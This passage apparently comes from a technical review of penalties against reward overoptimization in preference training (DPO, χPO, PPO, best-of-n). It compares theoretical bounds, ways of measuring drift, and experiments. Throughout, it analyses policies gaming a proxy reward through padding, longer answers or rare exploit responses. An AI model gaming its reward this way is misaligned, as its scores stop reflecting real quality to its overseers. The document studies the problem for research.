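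The table shows the regret of the exact DPO and χPO policies for the wrong reward function, compared with a policy that always gives the safe response.

| Preference pairs | DPO, best β | DPO regret | χPO, best β | χPO regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.0023 | 0.00003 |

A thousand times more data cuts DPO's regret by a factor of about four. This is the strongest form of the higher-curve claim, because each method uses its best β.

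The construction is also a deliberate worst case. The rare responses become rarer as the dataset grows, so they are always just rare enough to be missed, and the reward on the low-stakes prompt shrinks to match. In a fixed problem, more data would eventually include the rare responses and show which is valuable. The learner also has only two reward functions to choose from, and when they tie, it always chooses the wrong one. The slow rate disappears without the low-stakes prompt. On the risky prompt alone, DPO at its best β has a regret of 0.03 with 1,000 pairs, and this falls as 1/√n, though χPO still does better, at about 0.003. So the construction proves that no general guarantee of the χPO kind is possible for DPO, but it doesn't show how often real preference data resemble it.

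A popular fix fails for the same reason. Three papers from 2024 proposed adding a supervised loss to DPO that rewards the policy for keeping high probability on responses drawn from the reference policy. The goal is to choose the policy that does best against the least favorable reward function consistent with the data. Turning this into a simple loss requires swapping a maximum and a minimum, and the existing proofs justify the swap only when the set of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. Huang and colleagues point out that neural networks don't form such a set. In their construction, the supervised loss has the same value for both reward functions, so it can't break the tie at any weight.

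The failure depends on how small the set of reward functions is. If the set also contained the average of the two functions, both rare responses would have an estimated reward of ½, the supervised loss would favor that average, and the policy would keep both responses rare. A large network may well be able to approximate the average of two reward functions it can represent, but this isn't guaranteed.

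### The bound at ten nats

The theorem for χPO is useful only if C(μ) is moderate for policies worth matching. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, shows how fast the coefficient grows with KL:

C(π) = E_π[exp(log u)] ≥ exp(E_π[log u]) = exp(KL(π, π_ref)).

The two sides are equal only if every response that π gives has the same ratio. Otherwise C is larger, often much larger. In the first table's example, where a rare response becomes fifty times as likely, KL is 1.61 nats and exp(KL) is 5, while C is 25.

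Consider a comparator 10 nats from the reference policy. Over a response of 200 tokens that is only 0.05 nats per token, yet C is at least e¹⁰, or 22,026. The χPO experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used about 92,900 preference pairs. Setting R, V, L and the hidden constant all to 1, the bound with the best β is

e² · √(22,026/92,900) = 7.39 · 0.487 = 3.6.

Regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here. Every choice behind the figure keeps the bound small. The theorem requires R to be at least 1 and V to be at least R, so the bound exceeds the reward range by at least this factor, whatever the range is. At 95% confidence, L would be 3.7 even for a model that could represent only two policies.

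It would take 1.2 million pairs to bring the bound down to the full reward range, and 120 million to bring it down to a tenth of the range. With 92,900 pairs, the bound stays below the range only for comparators within 7.4 nats. These figures leave out the constant factor, which Huang and colleagues give in an appendix as 68 for the best β. With that factor, the bound is 1.6 even when the comparator is the reference policy, so at this dataset size the theorem doesn't rule out χPO making the model worse.

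The mildest comparator at 10 nats spreads its probability over a set of responses that the reference policy produces once in 22,026 draws. Only about eight of the dataset's 185,800 responses would belong to that set, which makes a guarantee hard to obtain.

### The remaining assumptions

The factor e^(2R) makes the required number of pairs grow as e^(4R). Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies that number by about 3,000 for the same accuracy relative to the reward range. The factor comes from learning rewards from comparisons, so it isn't a reason to prefer KL to χ².

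The best β is proportional to 1/√(nC(μ)) and also depends on R, V and L. A developer doesn't know C(μ) for the best policy worth matching. Huang and colleagues give a choice of β that doesn't require C(μ), but the bound then contains C(μ) instead of √C(μ). At 10 nats, where C(μ) = e^10, that makes the bound another 148 times larger. They also prove that when the policies come from a set of bounded reward functions, one value of β works for all comparators, although finding it still requires unknown quantities.

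The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent the exact optimum of the penalized objective under the gold reward. This amounts to being able to represent the gold reward itself. Under this assumption, the theorem deals only with errors that more data would remove. If raters systematically prefer flattering answers, then in this theory flattery is part of the gold reward, and no penalty corrects for it.

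Preferences must also follow the Bradley-Terry model. When they can be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a natural target is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm can then have a single-policy guarantee. They construct two problems in which such a policy has probability ratios of at most 2, but every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, no matter how much data it has.

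V limits the difference in implicit reward between any two responses, under every policy the network can represent. An ordinary network doesn't enforce this limit. If training pushes the log ratio of a long response down to −200, its implicit reward at β = 0.05 is about −10. The limit also forces every ratio below roughly V/β, which guarantees some coverage for all policies and so could be seen as assuming the problem away. Huang and colleagues reply that the mixed χ² optimum satisfies a limit of this size anyway, whereas a set of policies containing the KL optimum may need ratios near e^(R/β). They also analyze a version with a separate reward model and a slightly softened χ² penalty, and its guarantee doesn't involve V.

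The assumption that matters most in practice may be that the reference policy generated the responses in the data. Developers often train on pairs that other models generated. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Developers who train a smaller model on this dataset can't compute the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its own responses.

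The ratio π/π_ref then no longer measures how well the data cover a response. A χ² penalty may discourage responses that the data cover well but the reference policy rarely generates. It may also let the policy favor responses that the reference policy often generates but the data lack. The χPO experiment doesn't meet the assumption, because its reference policy is a Pythia model from 2023 and its preference pairs come from a dataset published in 2020.

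### Whether a loose bound can still pick the right penalty

A defender of χ² can accept all this and still argue that the proof is meant to identify which quantity to penalize, not to predict regret. The unknown constants all end up in β, which developers tune by experiment anyway. On this view, the case for χ² rests on the inequality E_π|e| ≤ √C(π)·ε, which has no counterpart for KL.

The reply has some merit. The inequality is tight when the reward model's error on each response is proportional to u, and overoptimization favors responses whose estimated rewards are too high. A penalty designed for that case could therefore help even where the numerical guarantee is too loose to be informative. In the three-response example, χ² beat every setting of KL, and that result didn't depend on any of the constants.

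But the inequality is tight only in that case, and reward models generalize. A response that the reference policy almost never writes may resemble many that it does write, and the reward model may then score it accurately despite the enormous ratio. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues use a second measure of coverage, which is how far two candidate reward functions can disagree about a response if they nearly agree on the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, this measure averages ten under the reference policy, and it stays moderate for any policy whose responses have ordinary feature values, even if their wording is very unlikely. If a reward model is well described this way, a χ² penalty restricts many harmless changes along with the harmful ones.

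A bound above the reward range also can't rank policies. Whether the coverage coefficient C is 22,026 or 100 million, the bound allows any regret within the reward range. The reply therefore depends on real errors growing roughly in line with √C while staying well below the bound, which is a question for experiments.

### KL penalties with a pessimistic reward

In the theorem for χPO, the pessimism comes from the penalty. Another option is to make the reward estimate pessimistic and keep the KL penalty. In the construction above, a pessimistic estimate would be zero for the two unseen responses, and a KL policy with a small β would then choose the safe response.

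*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* provides a general guarantee for this approach. The algorithm fits a reward function, subtracts an estimate of its uncertainty, and applies the usual exponential formula to the result. The number of samples it needs to come within ε of the best penalized score is proportional to 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy only. A matching lower bound shows that some such coverage factor is unavoidable for reverse KL.

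For χ² and other penalties whose f is strongly convex (its second derivative f″ stays above some positive number), the same paper proves a 1/ε rate with neither pessimism nor a coverage factor. A rough calculation explains the difference. A small error e in the reward estimate lowers the penalized score by an amount of order (1/β) · E_ref[e²/f″(u)]. For χ², f″ is constant, so this loss is proportional to the average squared error under the reference policy, which the data directly limit. For reverse KL, f″(u) = 1/u, so the loss is proportional to the average squared error under the trained policy, where the data may be sparse.

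This supports part of the case for χ², because an ordinary KL baseline has no pessimistic reward estimate and tuning β doesn't supply one. But it also shows that there are remedies other than changing the divergence. The ensemble method of Barla and colleagues also uses a KL penalty, and its single-policy guarantee doesn't require knowing who wrote the data, although the proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses.

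The 1/ε rates apply to the penalized score, so they can't be compared directly with the slower 1/ε² rate for χPO. A policy can be nearly optimal on the penalized score while the penalty keeps it far from the highest gold reward. Against a comparator μ, a KL policy within ε of the best penalized score has a regret of at most ε + β KL(μ, π_ref). If KL(μ, π_ref) is 10 nats, β must be at most 0.001 to keep the second term to 0.01. The number of samples also grows as 1/β, so reducing β in proportion to ε brings the requirement back to 1/ε². The coverage factor is then that of the optimal policy at that small β, which may be much less well covered than μ.

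Zhao and colleagues extend the 1/ε rate to forward KL, again with a pessimistic reward estimate and coverage of a single policy. They show that the slower rate returns here too when regularization is weak. Forward KL did worst in the three-response example but has the same rate as reverse KL and χ², which suggests that the rate is a poor guide to which penalty gives more gold reward.

Wu and colleagues (2026) analyze a class of f-divergences for online training, in which people keep labeling new responses as the model learns. One of their algorithms is optimistic rather than pessimistic. It raises the estimated reward of uncertain responses, because new labels will correct any mistake. Its total regret on the penalized score grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, for every f in the class. The class includes forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon, and the sum of χ² and reverse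 KL, but not χ² alone.

The choice of f affects only a constant in their bound, the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)) over all responses. The constant is 1 for reverse KL, at least 1 for forward KL and below 1 for the χ² mixture. For the mixture, the expression equals 1/(1 + 2u), so a single response whose ratio u falls to 0.01 raises the constant to 0.98 and nearly eliminates the theoretical advantage over reverse KL. In a small simulation with ten possible responses and a linear reward, Wu and colleagues found smaller gaps for the mixture than for reverse KL. But they measured each gap against the best score under that method's own penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which policy had the higher gold reward.

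## Measuring drift so that two regularizers can be compared

Theory doesn't settle which penalty works better, so the question needs experiments. An experiment can compare two penalties fairly only if both policies have drifted by the same amount. Researchers measure drift in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which penalty looks better.

### Equal β is not an equal budget

In the earlier example with a dull answer, a good answer and a rare exploit, the reverse KL policy at β = 0.5 drifts 0.47 nats from the reference policy (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), and the χ² policy only 0.13 nats. The χ² policy's gold reward is 0.25, compared with 0.27 for reverse KL, so an experimenter who gave both penalties the same β would conclude that χ² was slightly worse.

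Each of the other rows in the table pairs the χ² policy at β = 0.2375 with the reverse KL policy that matches it on one measure of drift. The χ² measure of drift has no factor of ½ here.

| What is equal | Proxy reward, reverse KL | Proxy reward, χ² | Gold reward, reverse KL | Gold reward, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.287 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| KL = 0.47 | 0.499 | 0.492 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
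| χ² = 1.65 | 0.452 | 0.492 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Largest ratio = 9.0 | 0.284 | 0.492 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Proxy reward = 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Reverse KL and χ² each give the higher proxy reward when the two policies are matched on that penalty's own divergence. This is the built-in advantage described earlier, and it doesn't extend to gold reward. In this example, χ² gives more gold reward at equal drift, whichever measure is used, and only the comparison at equal β doesn't show this.

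The same β can produce different amounts of drift even when the divergence stays the same. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same difference of log ratios. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other two methods for the same β, and the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger models.

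### Whole-response and per-token KL

Most papers measure drift by the reverse KL of whole responses, averaged over prompts. The usual reason for keeping it small is that the trained model then retains most of the reference model's capabilities (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*).

KL is only loosely related to changes in reward and behavior, though. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially with little increase in KL. Measured KL also describes only the prompts tested. Two models with the same KL on summarization prompts may have drifted by very different amounts on programming prompts.

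Whole-response KL grows with length. If training doubles the length of answers and leaves the drift at each token unchanged, KL doubles too, which makes a penalty that permits longer answers look worse. Per-token KL corrects for this. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model, each on one reward, and compared how far each copy moved. A copy rewarded for brevity might stop after nine tokens, while one rewarded for correct answers wrote hundreds, so they divided the average whole-response KL by the average response length.

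Dividing by length has the opposite bias. A policy that drifts 10 nats over 200 tokens has a per-token KL of 0.05. If it adds 200 tokens of padding on which it matches the reference model, the figure falls to 0.025. Per-token KL therefore favors a regularizer that lets answers grow, and padding is a common form of overoptimization. Dividing by length also hides a change in a single token, such as "no" instead of "yes" at the start of a long answer.

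Drift per token needs a definition because it can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose one sampled response drifts 5 nats over 10 tokens and another drifts 5 nats over 490. Dividing total drift by total tokens gives 0.02 nats per token, but averaging the two responses' rates gives 0.26.

Length can also affect win rate, because the judge may score long answers higher. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the penalized model did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL, although it did better once they corrected the win rates for length. Both versions still overoptimized. Reporting mean response length beside KL lets readers check for this effect.

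### Forward KL and the square root of KL

Forward KL is convenient to measure because it needs only text sampled from the reference policy, but for that reason it largely misses new behavior. Suppose the trained policy gives one peculiar response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Reverse KL is 6.2 nats if the reference policy gives that response one time in a million, and 13.1 nats if it does so one time in a trillion. Forward KL is 0.69 nats in both cases.

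Li and colleagues saw this in tests on math problems and programming. Copies of two Qwen models drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far in per-token reverse KL when trained on an easily exploited reward as when trained on correctness. With forward KL, the ratio on math problems ranged from 0.2 to 2.8, and one model drifted farther when trained on correctness. A comparison that uses forward KL would thus favor a regularizer that lets a model produce strange new responses as long as it still produces the old ones.

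Many plots use the square root of KL. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so moving a 50/50 split to 52/48 produces four times as much KL as moving it to 51/49. The square root behaves more like a distance. Plotting against it also straightens the proxy reward curve. If proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, the largest possible gain at a given KL is √(2 KL) standard deviations, and Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL.

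Using √KL instead of KL as the drift axis changes fitted curves and the areas under them, but not which policies count as matched, since two policies with equal KL have equal √KL. On an axis that ends at 10 nats, the range from 0 to 1 nat takes up 10% of the length with KL and 32% with √KL. An average over the whole √KL axis therefore gives more weight to low drift, which favors whichever method does best there.

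### Estimating KL and χ² from samples

Researchers can't sum over every possible response to compute KL exactly, so they sample responses from the trained policy and average log(π/π_ref) over them. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL never is.

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the noise in KL estimates for a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive movie reviews. With one response for each of 512 prompts, the estimate averaged 6.76 nats and had a standard deviation of 0.16. They reduced the deviation to 0.11 by replacing the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. Doubling the sample would have reduced it by about as much, but the new estimate also can't be negative.

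Another popular method adds π_ref/π − 1 to each log ratio, which also prevents negative estimates. In the same test it gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model occasionally wrote a kind of negative review that the original model had written often, and then π_ref/π was very large.

Estimating χ² has a similar weakness, but with the ratio inverted. The coverage coefficient, 1 + χ², averages π/π_ref rather than its logarithm, so a few responses with huge ratios can supply nearly all of it. Suppose the trained policy gives some odd response once in a thousand times, while the reference policy gave it once in a hundred million. The ratio is 100,000, and the true coefficient is about 101. A sample of 256 responses has a 77% chance of missing the odd response, which gives an estimate of about 1. If the response appears once, the estimate is nearly 400. In the same two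 cases, the KL estimates are −0.001 and 0.044, against a true value of 0.011. Both errors are too small to matter on an axis of several nats.

The problem gets worse as drift increases. For the exponential policy with normally distributed proxy rewards, at a KL of 5 nats, about 40 responses are enough to estimate KL with a standard error of 10%, but estimating the coverage coefficient with the same precision requires 2.2 million. Sampling from the reference policy instead doesn't help, because it almost never produces the responses that contribute most to the coefficient.

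χ² is still attractive in principle because of its link to the reward model's error, but it favors the χ² penalty and counts a rare, harmless rewording as heavily as a rare exploit. It is also extremely sensitive to length. If each token independently contributes a coefficient of 1.05, the coefficient for 200 tokens is about 17,000, and for 400 tokens it is about 300 million.

The largest probability ratio also favors the χ² penalty, which caps the ratio at a lower value. Its estimate is even less reliable, because the largest ratio in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. A high percentile of the log ratio, such as the 99th, is steadier, but it doesn't measure behavior that occurs less than 1% of the time.

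Sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before the model picks a token, changes all these numbers. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two tokens and the trained model prefers one of them by 80% to 20%. At temperature 1, the KL for that token is 0.19 nats. At temperature 0.5, the trained model's split becomes 94% to 6% and the KL rises to 0.47. If an experimenter samples at 0.5 but computes the log ratios from the unsharpened probabilities, the result is 0.39, which isn't the KL at either temperature. Li and colleagues measured drift at temperature 1 on 256 held-out prompts. Any fixed temperature can work, provided that both methods use it and that the log ratios are computed from the same probabilities used for sampling.

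### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling improves responses without any training of the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL from the reference policy has a simple formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation ranks each possible response between 0 and 1 by its proxy reward. Ranks are uniform under the reference policy, and the highest of n uniform draws has density n·s^(n−1) at rank s. That density is also the probability ratio between the best-of-n policy and the reference policy. Averaging its logarithm over best-of-n responses gives the formula, and averaging the ratio itself gives a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n − 1), roughly n/2.

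| n | KL in nats | Coverage coefficient | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The derivation assumes that no single response is likely enough to appear twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula rises without limit as n grows. They also show that the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For n = 16, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if δ is below about 0.00002. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short answers to prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" do not. Papers that use the formula may therefore plot best-of-n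 at too high a KL, which makes it look less efficient than it is.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n during both the initial improvement and the later overoptimization. Best-of-n searches near the reference policy, and its KL grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimized.

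The result about exponential policies explains where the extra KL goes. Let π be any policy with the same average proxy reward as the exponential policy π_β. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

KL(π, π_ref) = KL(π_β, π_ref) + KL(π, π_β).

The last term is drift that doesn't raise the proxy reward. For normally distributed rewards, best-of-1,000 raises the average by 3.24 standard deviations at a KL of 5.91 nats, while the exponential policy needs 5.25 nats for the same gain. About 0.7 nats of best-of-1,000's drift therefore adds no reward. If the rewards in the experiments by Gao and colleagues were roughly normal, most of PPO's extra KL came from changes that didn't raise the proxy reward.

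Wasted drift can look like a difference between penalties. Suppose two methods go through the same sequence of gold rewards, but one uses twice as much KL to get there. Plotted against KL, its gold reward rises, peaks and falls later. The peaks are equally high, but the method that uses more KL looks worse at KL values below both peaks and more resistant to overoptimization at values above them. Two penalties in the same PPO program are more alike than PPO and best-of-n, but changing the penalty alters every update, so it may also change how much drift is wasted.

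### Proxy reward as the yardstick

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids this problem, because both methods optimize the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike on such a plot, though PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain to match the gold reward of best-of-n. PPO's gold reward then peaked higher.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL can make a KL penalty look harmful. In those experiments, the penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL without measurably changing gold reward. So where gold reward was still rising with KL, a penalized run reached any given proxy reward at a lower KL, and with less gold reward, than an unpenalized run.

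Proxy reward has other limits as a measure of drift. It ignores wasted drift, so it favors a regularizer that damages unrelated behavior over one that doesn't. If the reward is pass or fail, the difference between the methods shrinks as both approach a perfect score. Both policies also need the same scorer. DPO and χPO compute their implicit rewards with different formulas, so an experimenter has to train a common reward model for them.

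### Diversity and other abilities

A penalty is supposed to preserve useful properties of the reference model, and an experimenter can measure some of them directly. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful design from image generation. It compares ways of using a reward to train diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in a series of steps. None of its comparisons isolates a change of divergence, but the design would work for testing one.

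They first held reward fixed. In one test, at checkpoints with similar reward, a model trained on any five of the 20 steps produced more diverse images than one trained on all 20. In another, each method generated furnished 3D rooms with a television stand facing a bed. When each method had reached the same average reward, they counted the rooms with overlapping furniture, which the reward did not penalize. Furniture overlapped in 59% of rooms with their own method and 63% to 64% with two other methods, compared with 54% before training.

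They then reverse the design, choosing checkpoints with an Inception Score of about 1.28 and comparing how well the images match the prompts, separately for common and rare prompts. The Inception Score uses an image classifier and is high when individual images are easy to recognize and the collection covers many categories. Their method again does better, with a larger advantage on rare prompts. Holding each quantity fixed in turn helps prevent a method from looking good only because it stopped early.

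Their main results table departs from this design by reporting each method at its own best checkpoint. They also summarize the trade-off by the area under the reward–diversity curve, which can rank methods differently from reward alone. On one set of prompts, the competing method DanceGRPO had a slightly higher reward than iADD (0.389 against 0.383) but a much smaller area (39% against 84%).

Which method appears more diverse depends on the measure. DanceGRPO had a lower Inception Score than BranchGRPO, but its images for a single prompt differed more from one another. For text, diversity measures tend to favor forward KL, which keeps some probability on every response, over χ², which can assign zero probability to low-scoring ones. Some of the variety lost under χ² may consist of bad answers that aren't worth keeping.

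Tests of other abilities avoid this last problem because they give no divergence an advantage by construction. An experimenter can run the reference model and each trained model on tasks that the reward did not cover, such as translation or programming after training on summaries, and plot gold reward against the drop in test scores. However, these tests reveal only the drops that someone thought to look for, and detecting small ones takes many test questions.

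### A matched-budget protocol

A comparison between reverse KL and a rival can then proceed as follows.

1. Tune both methods as described at the start, with a sweep of β wide enough that the two sets of runs cover the same range of measured drift.
2. Train several runs with different random seeds at each setting, or at least at the settings near each method's peak.
3. Measure every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts, with the same temperature, length limit and estimator. Record whole-response KL, mean length, proxy reward from a common reward model, and gold reward.
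4. Plot gold reward against at least two yardsticks that favor different methods. KL and proxy reward are a practical pair. χ² belongs beside them only with an error bar that shows how few samples determine it.
5. Compare the whole curves where they overlap. If one method has no runs between 5 and 8 nats, there is nothing to match in that range, and a fitted line can't fill the gap.

Error bars have to cover both the uncertainty in measuring each checkpoint and the variation between training runs. More prompts and samples reduce only the measurement uncertainty, on both axes. Ten checkpoints from one run share a seed and a history, so they shouldn't count as ten independent results. Resampling whole runs, with all their checkpoints, gives a more accurate uncertainty band around each curve.

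Amini and colleagues show one way to test whether two curves differ, in a study of two methods for estimating the KL term during training. They trained 18 models with each method at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and identified the Pareto front, meaning the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Their new method supplied 76% of the front, and 95% of the part below 5 nats. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the method labels to estimate how often chance alone would produce a result this lopsided.

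The same test would suit two divergences if its reward axis showed gold reward. The original test used the reward that the models were trained on, which is reasonable when both methods use a KL penalty but would favor reverse KL over χ². The share of the front also doesn't measure the size of the advantage, so the comparison should also report the vertical gap between the curves, with its error band.

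The peak gold reward of each curve can be compared without measuring drift. Suppose χ² has more gold reward than reverse KL at equal KL but less at equal proxy reward, and the two peaks are level within the error bars. Then the advantage depends on how drift is measured, and a developer who tunes both methods gains no gold reward by choosing one over the other. A higher peak on fresh prompts would remain an advantage under any measure of drift.

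## Whether penalties shift the curve in experiments with a synthetic judge

Most controlled studies of overoptimization follow Gao and colleagues in using a large reward model as a synthetic judge. The stopping-point claim comes from their experiment, in which a KL penalty did not shift the reward–drift curve. More recent experiments have shifted it, either with a reverse KL penalty used in a new way or with a regularizer that isn't a divergence.

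### The synthetic design

Gao and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models and the prompts behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Their experiment had five steps.

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on answers written by people. This was the reference policy.
2. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth.
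3. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 labeled pairs, a tenth of which they held back for testing.
4. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
5. They optimized policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

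The labels contain no random noise and are more consistent than human raters' labels, because the response with the higher gold score always wins. The proxies' errors therefore come from their limited size and data, and from how they generalize to responses unlike those in the pairs.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues set the reference policy's average gold reward to zero and measured drift by d = √KL. Two formulas fit the gold reward well:

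best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a controls the initial climb and b controls how strongly the curve bends downward. (The original letters are α and β, but β is the penalty strength here.) The second formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it held up when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

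Setting the slope of each curve to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d, and the reward falls back to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL.

The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to b. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats with a height of 1.79. If b falls by a fifth, the peak moves to 70 nats and its height rises to 2.68. A regularizer that bent the curve only slightly less could therefore raise the peak substantially.

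Better reward models do bend the curve less. As the proxy reward models grew, b fell smoothly, while the same value of a fit the reinforcement learning runs at every proxy size. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs barely beat chance. Training for four passes over the same pairs instead of one did not raise the gold reward.

Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

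### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues fixed both the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters and ran PPO at several penalty strengths. With a stronger penalty, KL and gold reward both leveled off sooner. But runs that reached the same KL had the same gold reward, whatever the penalty. Training with a weak penalty or none and stopping early could therefore have produced an equally good model.

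The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL, as the earlier result about exponential policies predicts, but gold reward did not measurably increase. This is surprising because, if the proxy's errors had been independent normal noise, part of any extra proxy reward should have been matched by an increase in gold reward.

This result is weaker evidence about other divergences than it may seem. Under exact optimization, each value of β gives one reverse KL policy, so a sweep of β traces a single curve by construction. In the earlier example with a dull answer, a good answer and a rare exploit, all the reverse KL policies lie on one curve, but the χ² policies lie on a higher one. The new finding from Gao and colleagues is that partly trained policies lie on the same curve as penalized ones.

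Gao and colleagues based their warning about hyperparameters on evidence they had seen, and they mostly used default PPO settings. They tested the penalty at only one policy size and one proxy size. Their runs without a KL penalty were still regularized, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. They noted that this limit slows the drift from the initial policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, though they didn't know why. Restraining a policy relative to its recent self may therefore differ from restraining it relative to its starting point.

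*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also found a single curve when it compared PPO with KLQ, an algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token under a KL penalty. Across a range of penalty strengths, on one summarization dataset and one dialogue dataset, the two algorithms reached nearly the same reward model score at each KL. The default settings had been chosen for PPO, so KLQ may have had room to improve. Both algorithms optimize a reward with a reverse KL penalty, so we would expect their results to agree if both do it well.

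*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a general reason to doubt penalties. A KL limit shrinks the set of policies that training can reach, but training still maximizes the same flawed proxy within that set. Correcting the reward itself would be more direct. The argument applies equally to χ², but the choice of divergence can still matter, because each divergence allows a differently shaped set of policies, and the proxy makes fewer errors on some sets than on others.

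### Direct methods follow a similar curve

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. In the Pythia experiments described earlier, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset, with the resulting win rates used in place of gold reward.

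They tested three losses. Write z for β times the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and the rejected response.

| Method | Loss | Behavior as z grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | reaches zero at z = 1, then rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | reaches zero at z = 1, then stays there |

For all three, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased across the seven values of β. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once. DPO and SLiC showed the same pattern in tests with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and a dialogue dataset.

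The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which is the best-of-n shape, did about as well, so these data are not enough to choose between the two shapes. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

IPO appeared less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. But IPO also drifted less at the same β, as its loss would suggest, since it penalizes any z above 1. Comparing the methods at equal β therefore can't establish whether IPO has a better curve or only stops earlier on the same one, before any decline at high drift. All three methods also use the log ratio that comes from reverse KL, so the experiment varies the loss function but not the divergence.

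The length penalty described earlier changed DPO's curve but didn't fix overoptimization, and Rafailov and colleagues think it may even have made it worse. They also measured how much of each model's log ratio a linear function of response length could explain. Length explained more for small models and under tight KL budgets. So a strong KL penalty can leave a policy with the improvements that are easiest to learn, such as writing longer answers, rather than a smaller version of the same improvements.

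The DPO loss also doesn't determine a single policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain only the first two, and each of them beats the other once. The loss is then lowest whenever the first two responses have equal probabilities. A policy that splits 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% has the same loss as one that splits 1%, 1% and 98%, although the second nearly always gives a response that no rater saw. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to unseen sequences, and repeated DPO runs gave noisy results. When many policies have the same loss, the starting point and path of training determine which one a developer gets.

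### Resetting the reference policy

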